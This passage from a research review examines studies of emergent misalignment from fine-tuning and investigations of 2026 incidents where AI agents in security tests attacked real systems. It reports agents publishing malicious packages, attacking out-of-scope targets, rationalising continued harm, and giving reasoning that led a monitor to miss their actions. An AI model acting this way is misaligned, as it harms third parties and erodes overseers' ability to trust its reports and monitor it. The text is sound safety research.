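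However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and its score on that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This may mean that narrow and broad misalignment both depend on the persona, which fits the inference account. It may also mean that the model could no longer learn to play any bad character, or simply that the fine-tuning failed to teach the bad advice. Nadaf did not run the tests that would separate these explanations. The random control removed the same number of dimensions but not the same share of the activations, so some of the effect might come from removing a heavily used part of the model.

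A subspace can also contain several directions. It could include a toxic persona, a sarcastic one and a careless one, and removing it would remove all three. Nadaf's result therefore supports a single cause only if the whole subspace counts as one thing.

For the last row of the table, Nadaf prevented two kinds of weight matrix from changing along the subspace during training, but the model became just as misaligned. This can happen because a change in another direction can raise the readings in the subspace at later layers, much as perpendicular refusal directions affect one another. The subspace may therefore be a shared route by which misalignment reaches the output, even if the weight changes that cause it are scattered. Removing the subspace from the activations after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Other routes may carry the rest, or removal may work less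 well at that stage. All of these results come from one model.

### Three attention heads and a remainder

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that produce misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each version, they computed a direction from misaligned and aligned replies. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activations towards that direction.

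Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number among the 368 candidates would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. But all three versions started from the same model, and some heads may influence that layer strongly after any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir therefore replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared the result with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

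| Share of answers misaligned | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Each set of five heads included two that were not shared by all three versions, so the reductions are not the effect of the shared heads alone. Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads by copying the heads' outputs from one version to another. On average, the copied outputs had 59–119% as much effect on a version's preference for misaligned replies as its own outputs did. The shared heads therefore seem to function similarly in each version, at least on this fixed set of replies, which all came from the medical model.

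After the replacement, the medical model still had 59% of its original misalignment, the financial model 25% and the sports model 27%. The remaining misalignment could come from a separate mechanism. It could also come from other components that feed the same persona representation, since fine-tuning also changed the MLP layers and the search covered only attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim to have found a complete circuit.

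Some misalignment can remain even when there is only one cause, if the experimenter has weakened it without removing it. Suppose a single signal has values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in five answers, and an answer counts as misaligned if the signal is above 3. Four answers are misaligned. Halving the signal gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so two are still misaligned. To distinguish a weakened single cause from a second cause, researchers could replace the heads and check how much of the persona signal is left in the answers that remain misaligned.

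### The same rate of misalignment, different behaviour

If fine-tuning only strengthened or weakened one persona, models with the same overall rate of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), using eight open models and 13 training datasets. They measured the rise in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, as a share of the largest possible rise. They compared these profiles with the overall misalignment rate on the eight questions researchers usually use.

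The overall rate tracked the average rise across the behaviours well (rank correlation 0.84), but it left 40.5% of the variation in profiles unexplained. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the usual questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

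These differences don't all imply separate causes. Many pairs compare different base models, so one persona could have acted on models with different dispositions. The profiles were also more alike at high rates. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so differences between base models can't explain their results. Its profile still varied with the training data, and no fine-tuned version matched the profile produced by any single latent. The strength of one persona can therefore explain much of how misaligned a model becomes, but not what form the misalignment takes.

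### Why some prompts trigger misalignment and others do not

Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of the 83 groups of prompts. The share of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that similarity to the training data predicts much of this variation. They ran the original model on each test prompt and on the training prompts, and calculated

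distance = 1 − cosine(activation on the test prompt, average activation on the training prompts).

The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) analysed individual questions separately in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and used the original activations to predict 20–50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. They point out that the training data must matter too, since otherwise every dataset would lead to misaligned answers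 on the same questions.

Dubiński and colleagues produced sharper contrasts by mixing harmful and harmless training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas".

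Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a general evil persona. When they told models to be evil in the prompt, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08 (individual models ranged widely, from −0.66 to +0.69), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. This difference is good evidence against a complete switch of character. But a shared representation could produce both patterns, because an instruction to be evil applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning may activate the same persona only when a question resembles the training data.

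Their comparison of directions is harder to reconcile with a single cause. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. Haseeb and Tahir's three models all learned from advice, so the finding of shared heads may not extend to models trained on code.

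These results don't quite rule out a shared persona, because a difference in means also includes anything else that distinguishes misaligned replies from aligned ones. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the strength of the persona and the second is how much the text resembles code. In the code model, misaligned replies differ from aligned ones by (1, 1). In the medical model, aligned replies are at (0, −1) and misaligned ones at (1, −2), a difference of (1, −1). The cosine between the two differences is 0, although both contain the same persona. Removing the direction (1, 1) from (1, −2) gives (1.5, −1.5), which strengthens the persona. This is only one possible explanation for Olmo, but it shows why researchers would need to separate persona from format before concluding that the causes differ. Format clearly matters, since Li and colleagues found that the same harmful content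 caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when written as code instead of advice.

A persona may also fail in more than one way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes the assistant shifting towards harmful characters from the model losing its ability to keep characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep the questionnaire answers it originally gave as each character. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, that would show the shift can happen without the loss of that ability.

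Attempts to reverse emergent misalignment also suggest that a cause of misalignment can remain in a model that no longer appears misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers on their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still be misaligned on prompts with cues from code, even after further training on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared in their experiments once they controlled for the length of replies, and that previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently track behaviour during training.

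A persona that acts only on prompts resembling the training data would be a case of toy model B, with the persona as f and the resemblance as g. Researchers could test this in the model trained on fish recipes by measuring the persona subspace's readings on prompts about fishing trips and road trips, and by removing the subspace. If the account is right, the readings should be low on road trips even without the removal, and the removal should stop the misaligned answers about fishing trips. The persona would then explain why training on recipes leads to harmful advice for bored travellers, but only the resemblance to the training data would explain why the advice appears for fishing trips and not road trips.

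## What do internal causes explain when an AI agent misbehaves in a real incident?

Researchers who study refusal or lying can compare hundreds of similar prompts, but a real incident happens once and often lasts many hours. Its possible causes include the task, the software around the model and the people who set both up. In 2026, investigators had to explain several incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks) attacked real computer systems during security tests.

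Anthropic (2026) examined four such incidents, each involving a different version of its model Claude. All four happened in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left access open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

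- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down. It broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and broke into a third party's machine. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

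### From a mistaken belief to a biased one

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now named two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing, and recklessness means being willing to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

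Part of the new evidence came from showing Mythos 5 the same information in a different context. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 treated 72% of the results of its actions as part of a simulation and 1% as signs of the real internet, and did not address the question for the other 27%. When Anthropic showed each result by itself to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise evidence that the systems were real, but something earlier in the transcript changed how it interpreted that evidence.

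Bias may not have been the only cause. The copies had not seen the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. Even an impartial reader would give that statement some weight. Anthropic's interim account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), accepts that this false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

The model's answers to follow-up questions were less consistent. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of 1,881, it did so in only about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real remained. The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Describing the question as a private note raised the share that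 acknowledged possible real effects from 13% to 27%. At least some of these answers were therefore not straightforward reports of a belief.

### Replaying the incidents

To test causes, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. The table shows the most informative results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | Reasoning said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
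| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | No attempts by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of runs, up from 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the internet was simulated | Stopped in 0% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A public record showing that the company was real | Acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
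| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted in 23% of runs, mostly without changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Acted in 0% of runs |

Changing the research model's stated belief changed what the model did, so the statement was not just a by-product of its behaviour. A neutral statement in the same place raised the stopping rate to only 14%. But a sentence inserted into a model's own reasoning may also act as a hint about what to do next, so the experiment may have changed more than the model's belief.

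Hints changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real, saying so 89% of the time when asked, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Evidence about authorisation therefore changed its behaviour, while evidence that the company was real didn't. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and usually treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

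A model's false belief that it is in a simulation therefore cannot explain all four incidents. A tendency to persist is a better candidate for what they have in common. Anthropic replayed the incidents with an inserted reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. This is an interaction, because the reminder's effect depends on how much the model has done since reading it. The research model and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. The models may share a tendency to carry on, which each justified with whatever reasons were available in its situation.

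Replays also show how much of a single incident can be due to chance. The research model stopped in the original run, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns that started from the same point and lasted up to ten actions. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, the probability that it would still be attacking after 120 actions would be 0.945¹², or about 51%. If its decisions depend on one another, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know whether the decisions are independent.

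### When the model is told that the target is real

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026. It ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Unlike in Anthropic's incidents, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access.

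AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, tested whether the model had misunderstood its situation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When the researchers separately asked the model whether attacking would be harmful, it often agreed that it would.

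If a mistaken belief were the only cause and the edit had corrected it, attacks should have become rarer. The model may have accepted that the person was real and attacked anyway, which would fit its answers about harm. Or it may have still believed, despite the edit, that the target was simulated, as it often concluded in its written reasoning. That belief could still have contributed to the attack, but something other than the evidence must have sustained it. Under either explanation, the model was not simply fooled by misleading surroundings.

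The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, where one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. However, the two tests used different attacks and put the correction in different places. Anthropic's line appeared in the output just before the model acted, while AISI's correction was in a summary of earlier work. Position may matter, since the scope reminder quickly lost its effect, but neither team is reported to have varied position and wording together.

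*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when the AISI incident was replayed from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. All four continued from the same events, so the difference must come from the models.

### Five candidate causes

The investigators could change some of the possible causes in replays, simulations or training, but only observed others.

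| Candidate cause | What investigators varied | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the situation | Evidence and statements about whether targets were real | Beliefs the models expressed during the incidents |
| Persistence | Distance from a scope reminder; a working way to give up | Long searches for other routes after the first ones failed |
| Prompt and tools | Limits on scope and authorisation | Open internet access; a prompt that wrongly denied it; faulty tasks |
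| Absent safeguards | Which safeguards would have flagged the recorded actions | All the incidents happened with safeguards off |
| Model version | Other models in the same transcripts and in simulations; training exercises | How often each model misbehaved in AISI's runs |

Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and this had a large effect. In replays that started from the point where its target had shut down, the model always ended the task within four turns. In replays that started later, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

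AISI's faulty tasks provide weaker evidence because nobody assigned them at random or changed them in replays. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage solutions that break the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

All 122 of AISI's runs had open internet access and disabled safeguards, so these conditions cannot explain why agents misbehaved in only ten. They can still be causes in a wider comparison. Mackie's idea of causal fields suggests that someone comparing these tests with sealed ones would name internet access first. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the testing firm Irregular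 made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, which also hacked a real target. A feature inside Claude could not explain why both companies' models did this.

A missing safeguard better explains why an attack got through than why the model attempted it. Anthropic ran its standard cyber classifiers on the three main transcripts and found that they would have blocked all three. But one of its internal monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The biased reasoning could therefore also contribute to harm by making the monitor less likely to flag the model's actions.

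Which model version behaves better depends on the situation. In replays of the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to take the next harmful step about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always declined. In replays of the research model's transcript, Mythos 5 declined about 38% of the time and Opus 5 almost never did. These replays covered only one turn each, and Opus 5 was always continuing another model's actions. In complete simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5. AISI also found similar attacks outside Claude, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carrying them out in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

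Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training for the difference between versions, but it did find one contributor: too few exercises that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. To test this, it trained a copy from the same midpoint with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had removed early versions of the exercises from Mythos 5's training and now considers that a mistake.

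### Activity during an incident is not yet a cause

Anthropic also examined the models' activations. Its main tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning on 234 actions. On 44 of these (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. Using this tool, Anthropic found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

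These readings suggest that Mythos 5 represented some doubt that it did not express, but they do not show that the doubt, or its suppression, affected the attack. The representation could have had no effect on behaviour, like the risk direction on legal prompts in toy model C. The tool's output can also include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own.

The signs of rationalisation are even harder to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the tool repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text. In Anthropic's comparison on the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway, and never appeared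 reliably in answers where it chose to stop. Only 15 other answers to that question said the model would not attack a real target. If the comparison used only those 15, fewer than one would be expected to show the signal at the same rate, so its absence would be weak evidence of a difference between the two groups.

Researchers would have to change such a representation to find out whether it caused the behaviour. They could strengthen the signal for "this is real" in replays and check whether attacks became rarer than with random changes of the same size. They could also weaken the signal for rationalisation and see whether the model stopped or continued without an excuse. The September assessment measured internal activations but changed only the text, so its strongest causal evidence is about what the models read and wrote, not about a particular feature or circuit.

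Anthropic's wider research plans reflect the same difficulty. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been hard to obtain, while translating internal activity into text was proving easier. The team is shifting towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor can use a signal that accompanies misbehaviour without causing it. One alarm per run is also enough, so the 44 readings from Mythos 5 would have been more than sufficient, provided harmless runs rarely produced the same signal.
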